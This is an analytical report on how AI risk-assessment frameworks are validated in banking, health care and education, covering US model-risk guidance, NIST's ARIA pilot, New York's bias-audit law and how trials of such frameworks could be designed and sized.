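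A bank could build its own framework around a narrower question: of the borrowers whom the credit model gave a 5% chance of default, did about 5% default, and was this true in every age group? The bank can look up the answer, but the question would be useless in a hospital. A sector framework specifies the harm, the data and the threshold, which makes it possible to test but means fewer organisations can use it. A general framework leaves those details to the user, so its designers can always blame poor results on the user's choices.

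Naming a sector doesn't make anyone run the test, however, and banking, health care and education have got to quite different points.

### How banks validate their models

US bank supervisors were publishing guidance on model validation by 2000. They use "model" to mean a quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. This guidance, usually called SR 11-7, set the pattern for the next 15 years.

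Under SR 11-7, a bank checked a model's design and data, monitored the model in use, and compared its output with what happened. None of the AI framework studies described earlier included that last step, which bankers call outcomes analysis. One form of outcomes analysis, back-testing, uses outcomes from a period that the developers did not use to build the model.

For example, a trading desk's model might forecast losses above $10 million on 1% of days, or two or three days in a year of 250 trading days. If there are ten such days, the model is almost certainly wrong, because a correct model would have that many in fewer than one year in a thousand if the days are independent. SR 11-7 also suggested checking whether the bad days cluster, since a model can be right on average and still fail in every crisis.

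Validators should generally be people who neither built the model nor use it, who have no stake in the result, and who have enough authority to get the model changed. The guidance warned against relying on users to find faults, because they are less likely to question a result that favours them.

Banks also had to study overrides, where staff ignore or reverse the model's output. If overrides are frequent or consistently improve the results, the model probably needs revision. When a bank adjusts a model, it should test the old and new versions against the same outcomes before switching.

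This approach suits banks because a bad credit model costs them money, and the loss appears in their accounts even if no one looks for it. It works less well when the harm falls on someone else. A bank finds out when a borrower defaults, but not when an applicant it refused would have repaid. The retailer knows just as little about the people its screening system turns away.

### What changed in April 2026

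On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), describes the new text as most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps outcomes analysis and independent challenge but is looser in several respects.

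| | SR 11-7 (2011) | April 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Quantitative methods, including those that use expert judgement as an input | Complex quantitative methods, but not simple spreadsheet arithmetic, most rule-based software, or generative and agentic AI |
| Model risk | Adverse consequences of decisions based on wrong or misused outputs | Adverse financial consequences |
| Review | At least once a year | Frequency depends on the model and its use |
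| Validators | Generally people with no part in building or using the model | People with enough expertise and independence; the rigour of the review matters more than the organisation chart |
| Non-compliance | Examiners often treated the guidance as binding | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance alone |

The last entry for 2011 comes from the law firm Davis Polk, which also reports that many people thought the old guidance was too prescriptive. Supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads a bank to break the law or adopt unsafe practices.

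The word "financial" narrows the definition of model risk, though perhaps less than it seems. The examples in SR 11-7 were financial loss, poor business decisions and damage to the bank's reputation, all harms to the bank. Other laws protect borrowers from discrimination, but a bank could follow either version of the guidance closely and still learn little about the creditworthy people it refused loans.

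The 2026 guidance also lets a bank do less about models it considers immaterial, based on their purpose and how much its business decisions rely on them. The bank may only need to list these models and watch for changes. A bank that used the retailer's CV-screening system could plausibly consider it immaterial because it affects no loans, even though it could matter a great deal to job applicants.

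It is unclear whether the looser rules will lead to more bad models. The agencies cite supervisory experience and industry feedback for the revision, but no comparison of banks that validated their models in different ways. Researchers might be able to make one by comparing trends in model errors at banks just above and just below the $30 billion line, before and after April 2026, if the banks shared their validation records.

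The new guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions with some independence) because the agencies consider them novel and fast-changing. It still covers a neural network that scores loan applications, but for a chatbot that advises borrowers, the bank has to work out suitable controls from its own risk management practices. The agencies' reason is understandable, but the exclusion leaves banks with the least guidance on the systems they have the least experience with. According to Davis Polk, the agencies promised to ask for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future".

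In November, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) gave the agency's examiners a separate framework for AI, which the OCC now calls "super intelligence" following an executive order. The framework has sixteen components, from privacy to testing, and suggests classifying each use by the consequences of failure, how much the bank lets the system do by itself, and how closely people oversee it. A simple program that can start payments may therefore be riskier than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents.

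That is a sensible way to decide where to look first, but it isn't validation. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), notes that the framework sets no enforceable requirements and that most of its suggestions are things a bank "may" do. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have a similar aid. Their umbrella group published questions, lists of documents and risk tiers for examiners in September, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). Banks have a tradition of checking older models against outcomes, but the new material for generative AI looks more like the general frameworks.

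### Risk indicators for AI in finance

The bank guidance doesn't specify how to measure whether an AI system is fair or easy to explain. *Artificial Intelligence risk measurement* (Giudici, Centurelli and Turchetta, 2024) proposes a set of measures called Key AI Risk Indicators (KAIRI). It groups the requirements then proposed for the EU's AI Act under four principles (sustainability, accuracy, fairness and explainability) and chooses statistical measures for each. Sustainability here mainly means that results hold up when the data change.

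The KAIRI paper applied the framework to four uses of AI that financial industry experts had picked as important, and concluded that it can measure AI risks effectively. The four cases are good evidence that an analyst can calculate the indicators, but not that the indicators predict later outcomes.

Later work in the same line, such as *S.A.F.E. metrics for high quality artificial Intelligence in finance*, derives all the measures from the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show how unequally a population shares its income. Each result is a percentage of the ideal. The accuracy measure works roughly as follows. Suppose four loans lost a bank $0, $0, $10,000 and $30,000, and a model ranked them correctly from safest to riskiest except that it swapped the last two. In thousands of dollars, the running totals of the losses are:

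| Order of the loans | Running totals | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0, 0, 10, 40 | 50 |
| The model's | 0, 0, 30, 40 | 70 |
| Worst possible | 30, 40, 40, 40 | 150 |

The score is the share of the distance from the worst order to the correct one that the model covers:

(150 − 70) / (150 − 50) = 80%

An analyst could do the same calculation for hospital costs or exam marks. But the score depends only on the order of the model's loss estimates, so a high score doesn't show that they are the right size.

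The other measures are less settled. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) acknowledges that fairness is less formalised in this approach than accuracy, robustness and explainability. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) applies three of the metrics to a well-known German credit dataset. A correlation between metrics was positive when the researchers disturbed the data with random noise, but negative when they used a tail-swap instead. A bank could therefore conclude that two good properties go together, or that it has to trade one for the other, depending on how its analyst disturbed the data.

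Researchers have used these measures on quite different problems within finance. Giudici's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence in Finance* describes applications to phishing detection and to the credit ratings of about 100,000 small and medium-sized firms in four European countries. The formulas should work in other sectors too, but each sector would have to work out for itself what score is good enough.

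Much of the banks' procedure would also transfer to the retailer. The retailer could have someone other than the developers check the forecast of 45 wrongful refusals, and test each new version of the software against the old one. If it bought the software, it could follow the 2026 guidance on vendors' models, under which a bank checks outcomes even when the vendor keeps the code secret. Studying overrides would need more care, because recruiters who never open refused applications will never override a refusal. The definition of risk as financial harm would not transfer, and the retailer would have to pay someone to collect the data on outcomes that a bank gets from its loan records.

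### Health care

Hospitals record outcomes too, but these are harder to trace to a piece of software because a patient's outcome may not reflect the quality of the advice. Jacob (2025), in *AI for IMPACTS Framework for Evaluating the Long-Term Real-World Impacts*, argues that existing frameworks concentrate on technical measures such as accuracy and neglect what happens in a clinic. Even a program that finds every fracture is of little use if it takes too long to open.

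Jacob's team searched four databases in July 2024, got 3,528 results and kept 44 studies. From these they drew 28 criteria for tools that clinicians use, in seven groups whose initials spell IMPACTS:

- integration with other systems and with daily work
- monitoring, governance and accountability
- performance and quality
- acceptability, trust and training
- cost
- technological safety and transparency
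- scalability and impact

The team has not yet validated the framework. It plans a Delphi process with experts and says the framework also needs testing in real health care settings. The experts can judge whether the criteria are sensible, but not whether tools that meet them do patients more good.

That second question is more pressing because of how the team chose its studies. The team left out assessments of individual tools, including pilots, because it wanted papers that discussed assessment criteria in general. The framework is therefore a synthesis of what researchers think hospitals should assess, and does not rest on a comparison of tools that helped patients with tools that did not.

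One researcher coded the studies, a second reviewed the coding, and a third helped settle disagreements. They chose not to calculate an agreement statistic. Leaving it out is common in this kind of qualitative research, but it means nobody knows whether another team would have found the same seven groups.

The groups on cost, training and fit with daily work would suit the retailer with small changes. The group on performance would be harder to adapt. A hospital can often find out later, for example from a biopsy, whether a patient had the disease, and so calculate how many cases the software missed. The retailer has no comparable test for whether an applicant it refused would have been good at warehouse work.

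De Santis and Esposito, in *Towards Trustworthy AI in Critical Systems*, start from legal duties instead of a literature review. Article 27 of the AI Act requires some organisations that use high-risk AI to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, covering rights such as privacy and non-discrimination. De Santis and Esposito combine this assessment with ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard for assessing the impact of AI systems, and match the requirements of both to things a hospital can measure. The table shows some of these measures and one way each could mislead.

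| Requirement | Possible measure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | Difference between groups in how often they get a favourable result | Groups may have different medical needs |
| Human oversight | How often a person takes part in the decision | A tired doctor may approve everything |
| Robustness | Accuracy on noisy data | Real data may go wrong in ways nobody tried |
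| Accountability | Completeness of the logs | The hospital may keep perfect records of bad decisions |

Like the retailer, the hospital also has to decide for itself what score is acceptable.

De Santis and Esposito describe the method as validated by a case study, in which they assessed a clinical decision-support system under simulated stress. A single case can show that someone can complete the procedure. It could also have exposed a serious flaw, such as a legal duty that nothing in the matrix measures. It can't show whether a second team would choose the same measures or reach the same ratings, and a simulation can't show whether patients came to less harm. De Santis and Esposito were also testing their own method, which hospital staff might find much harder to follow.

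Anyone reusing the matrix should check its references to the standards. De Santis and Esposito's summary of ISO/IEC 42005 begins with setting up an AI management system, which is the subject of ISO/IEC 42001, and several of the clause numbers also seem to come from that standard.

The layout of the matrix and the measures of record-keeping would transfer to any organisation covered by the AI Act, but the priorities would not. An hour without the software could be dangerous on a hospital ward, whereas the retailer's applicants could wait over a weekend.

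### Education

In education, researchers have started with the narrower task of rating the explanations that pupils read. Irigoyen and colleagues cite two 2026 datasets they helped create, EduEVAL-DB and AIriskEval-edu. Both are for assessing pedagogical risk, roughly the risk that an explanation teaches a pupil badly. The second covers AI-mediated explanations for school pupils of all ages.

Age-appropriateness needs its own scale. For example, a chatbot might wrongly tell a class of eight-year-olds that plants get their food from the soil, then correct itself with an accurate paragraph about chloroplasts and electron transport that none of them can follow. The second answer would pass a general test of factual accuracy, but a teacher would reject both.

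If teachers label enough explanations and agree well enough with one another, anyone can run an automatic rating tool on the same texts without the labels and measure how often it agrees with the teachers. Other researchers can repeat the test with a new tool and compare the results directly, which they can't do with a hospital's completed questionnaire.

Such a test would show whether the tool rates explanations as teachers do, but not whether pupils learn less from the ones it rates as risky. To find out, researchers could give similar classes explanations with different ratings, test what the pupils understood, and then correct any mistakes.

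The method would transfer easily. The retailer could ask experienced recruiters to label a few hundred refusals as fair or unfair, then use those labels to test each update. But the retailer would have to write its own criteria and collect its own labels. Criteria may not carry over even within education, because an explanation that suits sixteen-year-olds may be useless to eight-year-olds.

### Profiles as a bridge

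Because users of general frameworks need more detail, some designers publish profiles, which adapt a framework to a particular setting or technology. The best-known is the Generative AI Profile for NIST's framework, which Irigoyen and colleagues describe as covering risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, such as false statements, harmful content and infringement of intellectual property. It suggests measures including testing before launch, disclosing incidents and tracking where content came from.

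Irigoyen and colleagues mention the generative AI profile among NIST's sector profiles, but generative AI is a technology, not a sector. A hospital and a retailer that both use chatbots would start from the same profile, and each would still have to work out which false statements could hurt someone. The OCC's framework for examiners is closer to a sector profile because it applies general ideas about oversight and testing to payments, lending and fraud detection.

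The sources reviewed here contain no published evidence that a profile improves an assessment. Irigoyen and colleagues report no test of the NIST profile. The earlier reviews of tools don't provide that evidence either, because they give no usable count of tests of the general frameworks.

Testing a profile should be easier than testing a whole framework, because researchers can compare it with the general version. They could give twenty hospital teams the same description of a triage chatbot, with half using the general framework alone and half also using the profile. Safety specialists could then count the serious hazards each team found, without knowing which documents it had used. If the profile made no difference, hospitals would not need to use it.

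### Whether to aim for one framework

Irigoyen and colleagues criticise existing research for not producing a "coherent, universally applicable framework". Their own education datasets are as specific to one domain as anything they criticise, but this is consistent with their criticism if they see such datasets as parts of a larger whole.

There are good reasons to want a single framework. De Santis and Esposito argue that differences between the rules in the EU, the United States and elsewhere raise costs for companies that work across borders and can create conflicting demands on them. Many organisations also have no sector framework. The retailer, for example, has no equivalent of the OCC. Banks, hospitals and schools may also all build on the same general-purpose model. If each sector has its own categories and its own reports, people may mistake a fault in that model for three unrelated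 problems.

The opposing view is that validity always depends on the use. A school exam may be a valid way to place pupils in maths classes but a poor way to choose accountants, so it makes little sense to call the exam valid in itself. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes how Lee and Floridi looked for a fairness measure for mortgage lending and found that no existing measure suited their case. Lending is one of the most studied uses in fairness research, so other sectors are unlikely to find a ready-made measure.

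Even a framework built for one sector may not suit every organization in it. The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance warns that similar models can carry different risks at two banks, and that a practice may work at one but not at the other.

Taken to its limit, though, this argument would make all validation pointless, because next year's applicants always differ somewhat from this year's. A difference matters only if it affects the reason a method worked. Banks ask outsiders to check a model because developers tend to overlook faults in their own work, and there is no obvious reason that would be less true in a hospital. Banks can also check predicted defaults against records of borrowers' missed payments, but the retailer has no comparable record for someone it refuses.

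A universal procedure is therefore a more realistic aim than a universal score. Canada's questionnaire uses the same four levels for every federal department, whether the system being assessed handles benefits or parole. To know that Level III means the same thing in both cases, someone would have to show that the questionnaire's points track harm in both.

Organisations can still share what they learn about a model they both use. If a bank discovers that the model behind its chatbot misreads dates in scanned documents, it should tell a hospital that uses the same model. The hospital would then have to find out how a misread date affects a prescription.

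## Trials within and across organisations

A hospital that borrows a bank's procedure can only find out whether it works there by trying it. Several organisations have tried AI assessments on products they use or are about to launch, and New York City has made one kind of assessment compulsory for some employers. These trials are more realistic than the small usability studies described earlier, in which people often worked alone on public datasets. But the organisations in the pilots volunteered, and some organisers wanted to promote their method as well as test it.

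| Trial or field study | Organisations | What it measured | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot | 17 users of generative AI and 16 testing firms | How the firms chose, ran and marked their tests | None described | Four practical recommendations |
| NIST's ARIA pilot | 5, with 7 applications | Whether applications broke their rules, and what users thought of them | None described | Risk scores that varied with the type of test |
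| Search of New York employers' websites | 391 | Whether they had posted a bias audit and a notice | None | 18 audit reports and 13 notices |
| Review of New York's bias audits | 31 | The contents of 116 audits | None | 83% lacked race or sex data for some applicants |
| State check on New York City's enforcement | 32 | Possible violations | The city's own review of the same companies | 17 possible violations, where the city had found very few |

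None of these studies compared organisations that used a framework with similar ones that did not, so none can show whether using a framework reduces harm. They provide some evidence on usability and reliability. In New York, effectiveness has been hard to measure even though the assessment is compulsory.

### Outside testers in working organisations

The Singapore pilot mainly provides evidence about usability. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, it paired 17 organisations that use generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. They came from Singapore and eight other places and worked in ten industries, including banking and health care. Twelve of the applications tested were for an organisation's own staff and five were for outsiders.

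AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, launched the pilot in February 2025. Each application had to be live or about to go live, and had to be tested by a firm that had neither built nor deployed it. The firms had to test the whole application, not just the language model inside it. A hospital's record summariser, for example, could fail by retrieving the wrong patient's notes even if the model summarised them accurately.

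The participants found it hard to decide what to test. Most were interested in accuracy, the rules for their particular use, and harmful content. They rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to look for harmful content in applications for people outside the organisation. Nobody had the right test data ready, so people and AI created it. The firms mostly relied on human reviewers or other language models to mark the results, and many participants warned that the language models needed checking too.

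The Singapore participants struggled to choose which risks mattered and to find realistic test cases, both of which they had to do before they could measure anything. A framework that supplied examples of good test cases might help them more than another list of principles.

The pilot covered only technical tests, so it can't show whether staff could complete a whole framework, with its registers, criteria and reviews. Its organisers wanted to gather material for future standards and to make more people aware of how outside testing can build trust. A company that considered outside testing a waste of money had little reason to join. The pilot also can't show that the applications in it went on to cause less harm than those tested by their own developers.

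AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* describes a draft starter kit of voluntary guidelines covering false statements, undesirable content, data leaks and deliberate attacks, and reports that the first members of the next group of participants have joined. If the organisers gave the kit to a randomly chosen half of that group first, they could compare how many serious faults each half found. With only about 17 organisations, they would detect only a large difference, though the first pilot could not show even that.

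Ukraine has piloted HUDERIA, a risk assessment method focused on human rights, which the Council of Europe describes as non-binding guidance that governments may adapt. According to Queen Mary University of London, Ukraine's digital ministry led the pilot in 2024–2025 to introduce the country's AI community to HUDERIA and demonstrate its practical benefits on real products. A pilot meant to demonstrate benefits can reveal confusing questions, but it is a poor test of whether those benefits exist. The Council of Europe's committee on AI planned to make the method more detailed and usable during 2025–2026, which suggests that it thought usability still needed work.

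At the smallest scale, researchers tried a Societal Impact Assessment template with 15 research interns. Even a group this small is likely to reveal faults that affect many users. If a question confuses one user in five, there is a 96% chance that it will confuse at least one of 15, and if it confuses one in twenty, the chance is 54%. But interns don't represent everyone who would use the template. A senior researcher has more power to change a project and may have less patience with forms.

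### When two reviewers look at the same thing

NIST's pilot provides some evidence on reliability, though less than its size suggests. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes how five organisations submitted seven applications for three everyday tasks: discussing a television series without giving away the plot, planning meals, and planning trips. The tasks stand in for more serious ones. For example, an application that reveals a plot twist might also reveal private information.

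NIST tested the applications by giving them fixed prompts, having people try to make the applications break their rules (red teaming), and having other people use them normally (field testing). Seven annotators then judged 508 of the resulting conversations.

NIST (2025) reports two sets of judgements on whether an application broke its rules, one labelled "non-calibrated" and the other "calibrated". In the first, annotators answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and couldn't tell 111 times. In the second, they answered yes 49 times and no 218 times. More than one annotator could judge the same conversation, so a conversation may be counted more than once. Yes made up 29% of the yes-or-no answers in the first set and 18% in the second.

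The two sets may not cover the same conversations, so the difference between them doesn't establish that calibration made the annotators more lenient. The totals also don't show how often two annotators agreed about the same conversation. NIST could measure both by having every annotator judge the same 50 conversations before and after calibration, and reporting a statistic that corrects for chance agreement.

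NIST combines the annotators' judgements with the users' opinions into a risk score from 0 to 10, where higher is riskier. Here are its example scores for one meal planner.

| Type of test | Risk score |
|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.80 |
| Overall | 6.30 |

In all three of NIST's published examples, the overall score equals the highest of the three test scores. The meal planner's 6.30 therefore comes entirely from a script of eight prompts, one of which asked for hamburgers and hot dogs "the more raw, the better". Averaging the three tests would give 4.2. Using the highest score is cautious, but it overstates the risk unless real users are likely to make such requests.

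NIST calls this a measure of "validity", meaning how well the application's output met the requirements for its intended use. That isn't construct validity, because an application could score well on these questions and still be dangerous in ways they don't cover. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* says the programme is not designed for oversight or certification, so a low score shouldn't count as official approval.

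In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning evaluations of this kind. This makes a proper reliability test much easier, because two laboratories could follow the manual separately on the same application and compare their scores.

New York has already had something like that test, although nobody designed it as one. The city's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit and notify applicants. The consumer and worker protection department enforces it, and the State Comptroller's office later checked the department's work.

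Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the state found 17 potential violations among 32 companies where the city had found very little wrong. They write for DCI Consulting, which carries out bias audits under the law and could gain from stricter enforcement. But the law firm DLA Piper gives a similar account in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), which says that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city for inaccurate compliance reviews.

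These were potential violations, and the state may have read the rules more strictly than the city did. Even so, an employer could pass one official review and fail the other with the same paperwork. The reviewers also had a simpler task than most risk assessors, because they had to check whether employers had followed a law, not estimate the likelihood or severity of harm.

### What New York's law reveals about effectiveness

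Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It requires an independent auditor to compare how often a tool selects applicants of different races and sexes. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination.

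Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio. An employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The city's idea was that applicants could avoid unfair tools, and that publicity would push employers and software vendors to improve them.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports an early attempt to check whether employers were complying with the law. About five months after it took effect, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

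This doesn't mean that 95% of the employers broke the law, which applies only when an employer relies on a tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The retailer's system automatically rejects low-scoring applicants, so it would be covered if the retailer were in New York. A rival that used the same software but treated the score as one of several equal factors would not have to publish anything.

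The two companies' websites don't show which of them is covered. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or might be withholding an unfavourable audit. The paper calls this "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that visibly comply but not those that fail to comply, so they can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination.

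The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* says the law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. That may be right, but audits could also be scarce because some employers gave the score less weight to escape the law. That would be a real change in how they hire, though outsiders wouldn't see it.

The published audits don't settle the matter either. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for more than a year and found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. Those organisations included about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. More than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report, though the law doesn't cover all of that software.

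Of the 116 audits, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. In the students' smaller collection, 96% of the 386 ratios were above 0.8. These figures do not necessarily conflict, because the first is a share of audits and the second is a share of ratios. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, an audit with 20 ratios would have a 56% chance of containing at least one ratio below 0.8.

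Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. Suppose another 50 people apply in the example above without stating their sex, and all of them are women. If the tool rejects them all, the selection rate for women falls to 40 of 150 (27%) and the impact ratio to 0.53. If it advances them all, the rate rises to 90 of 150 (60%) and the ratio to 1.2. The published ratio would be 0.8 in either case, because it leaves these 50 people out.

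Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. If the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others, the figure was 28%. They acknowledge that the worst case is unlikely, but 28% is still too many for an employer to be reassured by a published ratio above 0.8.

Some audits hardly tested the tool. The law allows auditors to use test data when there isn't enough real data, and 16% of the reports did so. In some of these, the auditor used randomly generated scores. Such scores don't differ systematically between groups, so the tool would probably look fair however it treated real applicants. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, so an employer can rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants.

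*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two auditors could both follow the rules and publish different results for the same tool.

Even a careful audit with complete data could miss the fault in the retailer's original system. The system forwarded 20% of applicants without a career gap and 14% of those with one, so having a gap cut an applicant's chances by 30%. Suppose that half of the 20,000 applicants are women, and that 25% of the women and 5% of the men have a gap. The system would then forward 18.5% of women and 19.7% of men, and it would pass comfortably with an impact ratio of 0.94.

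Tracking whether each tool's results improve would be another way to judge the law, but Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers or auditors had overwritten the old report by posting the new one at the same web address. Without version numbers, it was also hard to tell whether a tool had changed between audits. A public archive of audits, which Gerchick and colleagues recommend, would solve much of this at little cost.

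### Why stronger trials are scarce

Employers have good reason to keep their results private, because publishing a low impact ratio may give evidence to people who want to sue them. *Null Compliance* calculates a theoretical maximum fine of $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day) for ignoring New York's law, and notes that a discrimination case can cost far more. An employer may therefore find it safer not to know whether its tool is biased. Researchers could offer to publish only combined results, but employers would also want assurance that a court couldn't obtain the individual files.

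Trials that rely on volunteers, such as NIST's evaluations, which were open to anyone who could submit a system and follow the rules, probably attract companies that already take risk more seriously than most. Suppose 4% of these careful companies have a serious incident each year, compared with 12% of others. If only the careful companies adopt a framework that does nothing, it will appear to cut incidents by two-thirds. Randomly choosing which volunteers use the framework would remove this error, but the result might still not apply to companies that would never have volunteered.

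Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that state auditors found that New York City assessed the risks of its own AI on a consultative or voluntary basis and relied on city agencies to report which systems they used. A researcher comparing assessed and unassessed systems would first need a complete list of both.

Many organisations also lack the staff to take part. *Where Are the AI Governance Roles?* (2026) reports a survey of senior managers at 351 organisations, most of which already used AI. Its figures imply that about 39% had no formal AI governance role, such as a responsible AI lead or an ethics committee. About eight had a specialist who audits algorithms. Of the 285 that described the authority of their most senior AI governance role, 58 (20%) said the role could approve or veto a system, and 39 (14%) called it symbolic.

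These figures are rough. The researchers chose organisations partly because they visibly used AI or were hiring for governance jobs, so governance roles may be even rarer elsewhere. Some of the answers are also hard to reconcile. The survey has 285 descriptions of a role's authority, but its other figures imply that only about 214 organisations had a formal role. A group of organisations with no such roles rated their own governance 2.9 out of 5 on average, higher than the average in two of the three other groups. This is another reason not to judge a framework by managers' own ratings of how well it works.

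The authority of the person who completes the questionnaire matters to a trial as much as staff numbers do. If that person can't delay a launch, even an excellent framework may have no effect. The trial would seem to show that the framework was useless, when the problem was that nobody had to act on it. Before the trial begins, researchers should record who can stop a launch in each organisation, and spread the organisations where the person completing the questionnaire can do so evenly between the groups.

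Assessors have an incentive to please the organisations they assess, which often choose and pay them, as Ziosi and colleagues noted of AI developers. Local Law 144 requires an auditor with no financial stake in the employer or the result, but an auditor that wants to be hired again still has this incentive. Gerchick and colleagues found only 11 auditors, three of which produced more than half of the reports. One auditor stated whether tools had "passed" its standards, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

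That doesn't prove the auditor was lenient, because employers may have kept failed audits private. To test for leniency, researchers could run a trial that assigns auditors at random, pays them from a common fund, and has a second auditor recheck some of their work. If auditors chosen by the client give better marks than auditors assigned to similar systems, the difference would be a fair estimate of the effect of being chosen.

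### How large a full trial would have to be

The remaining obstacle is cost. Suppose that 10% of organisations have a serious AI incident in a normal year, and researchers want to know whether a framework cuts this to 5%. They draw lots to decide which organisations use it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, each group needs:

n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.075 × 0.925) + 0.842 × √(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95))² / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 435

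Here 0.075 is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.842 sets the chance of detecting a real fall at 80%. The trial needs about 870 organisations in total, roughly fifty times the number that used generative AI in the Singapore pilot. Most would have no incident during the year. The researchers would expect about 44 organisations with an incident in one group and 22 in the other.

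Even 870 organisations may be too few. If a fifth of those told to use the framework never do, the rate in their group will be 6% instead of 5%, and each group will need about 720 organisations. The number needed also rises if organisations in the other group adopt a similar framework on their own. If an assessment costs €20,000, an invented but reasonable figure, 720 assessments would cost €14.4 million, not including pay for the people who look for incidents.

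Those people have to come from outside, because a good framework may make an organisation better at noticing its own incidents. Suppose the framework cuts the incident rate from 10% to 5%, but organisations without it notice only half of their incidents while those with it notice all of them. Both groups will report 5%, and the framework will appear to have no effect.

A trial can be much smaller if it measures a common harm, such as wrongful refusals in the earlier example of sixty employers with CV-screening systems. Suppose that 6% of refusals are wrongful at the average employer, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between employers. Thirty employers in each group would then give an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 1.5 points. The result might not hold for rarer and more serious harms.

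### Cheaper designs

Researchers can save more by introducing a framework in stages. Managers are more likely to agree to this than to a permanent comparison group, because every office eventually gets the framework. Researchers should choose the order at random, since otherwise the keenest offices will probably go first. In this invented example, the retailer's offices in three regions start using a framework at different times, and the table shows the share of refusals that are wrongful.

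| Region | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, starts in April | 8% | 5% | 5% |
| South, starts in July | 8% | 6% | 5% |
| West, starts in October | 8% | 6% | 6% |

If we compared only the north before and after it adopted the framework, we would attribute a fall of 3 points to the framework. But the south and west improved by 2 points over the same period without it, perhaps because of a software update. The framework's effect was therefore about 1 point, and the south's later improvement supports that estimate. A real study would need more than three regions, because chance differences between so few could produce the same pattern. The study would also fail if staff in the west borrowed the new checklist early.

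A company can run a similar trial with projects instead of offices. If it starts 200 AI projects a year, it could randomly assign each one to the full assessment or a short form, except for the most dangerous systems, which would always get the full assessment. This would test whether the extra work is worthwhile for ordinary projects. It couldn't test this for the most dangerous ones, where the assessment may matter most, because they would have no comparison group.

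To test reliability, several teams can assess the same system separately, as chemical engineers did with the ammonia stores. This takes a few weeks and doesn't require waiting for incidents. It is better to have four teams assess the same five systems than to have twenty teams assess one, because teams that agree about an easy case may disagree about harder ones.

The overlap between their registers can also give a rough estimate of how many hazards everyone missed. Suppose one team finds 12 hazards and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If the teams worked independently and every hazard was equally easy to find, the second team probably found about half of all the hazards, which implies a total of about 20 (12 × 10 / 6). The teams found 16 between them, so they missed about four. The true number is probably higher, because both teams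 tend to find the obvious hazards and miss the obscure ones.

Even when several teams agree on their findings, managers may not act on them, and researchers can test this separately. They could give managers a description of a screening system and ask each one whether to launch it. Half of the managers, chosen at random, would also receive a completed assessment, and half of each group would get a version of the system with a serious fault. A useful assessment should make managers reject the faulty version more often without making them reject the sound one. If rejections rise equally for both, the assessment has only made managers more cautious. Managers may reject a hypothetical system more readily than a real one, so the trial would test the assessment's influence, not its effect on harm.

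Governments could run the most realistic trial when they introduce a new law. A city that wanted compulsory bias audits could draw lots to decide which employers had to start this year and which next year. Starting before the law took effect, researchers could send employers in both groups pairs of fictitious applications that differed only in the applicant's race or sex, and compare the replies. The comparison would include every employer assigned to each group, so researchers wouldn't need to know which ones had a tool covered by the law.
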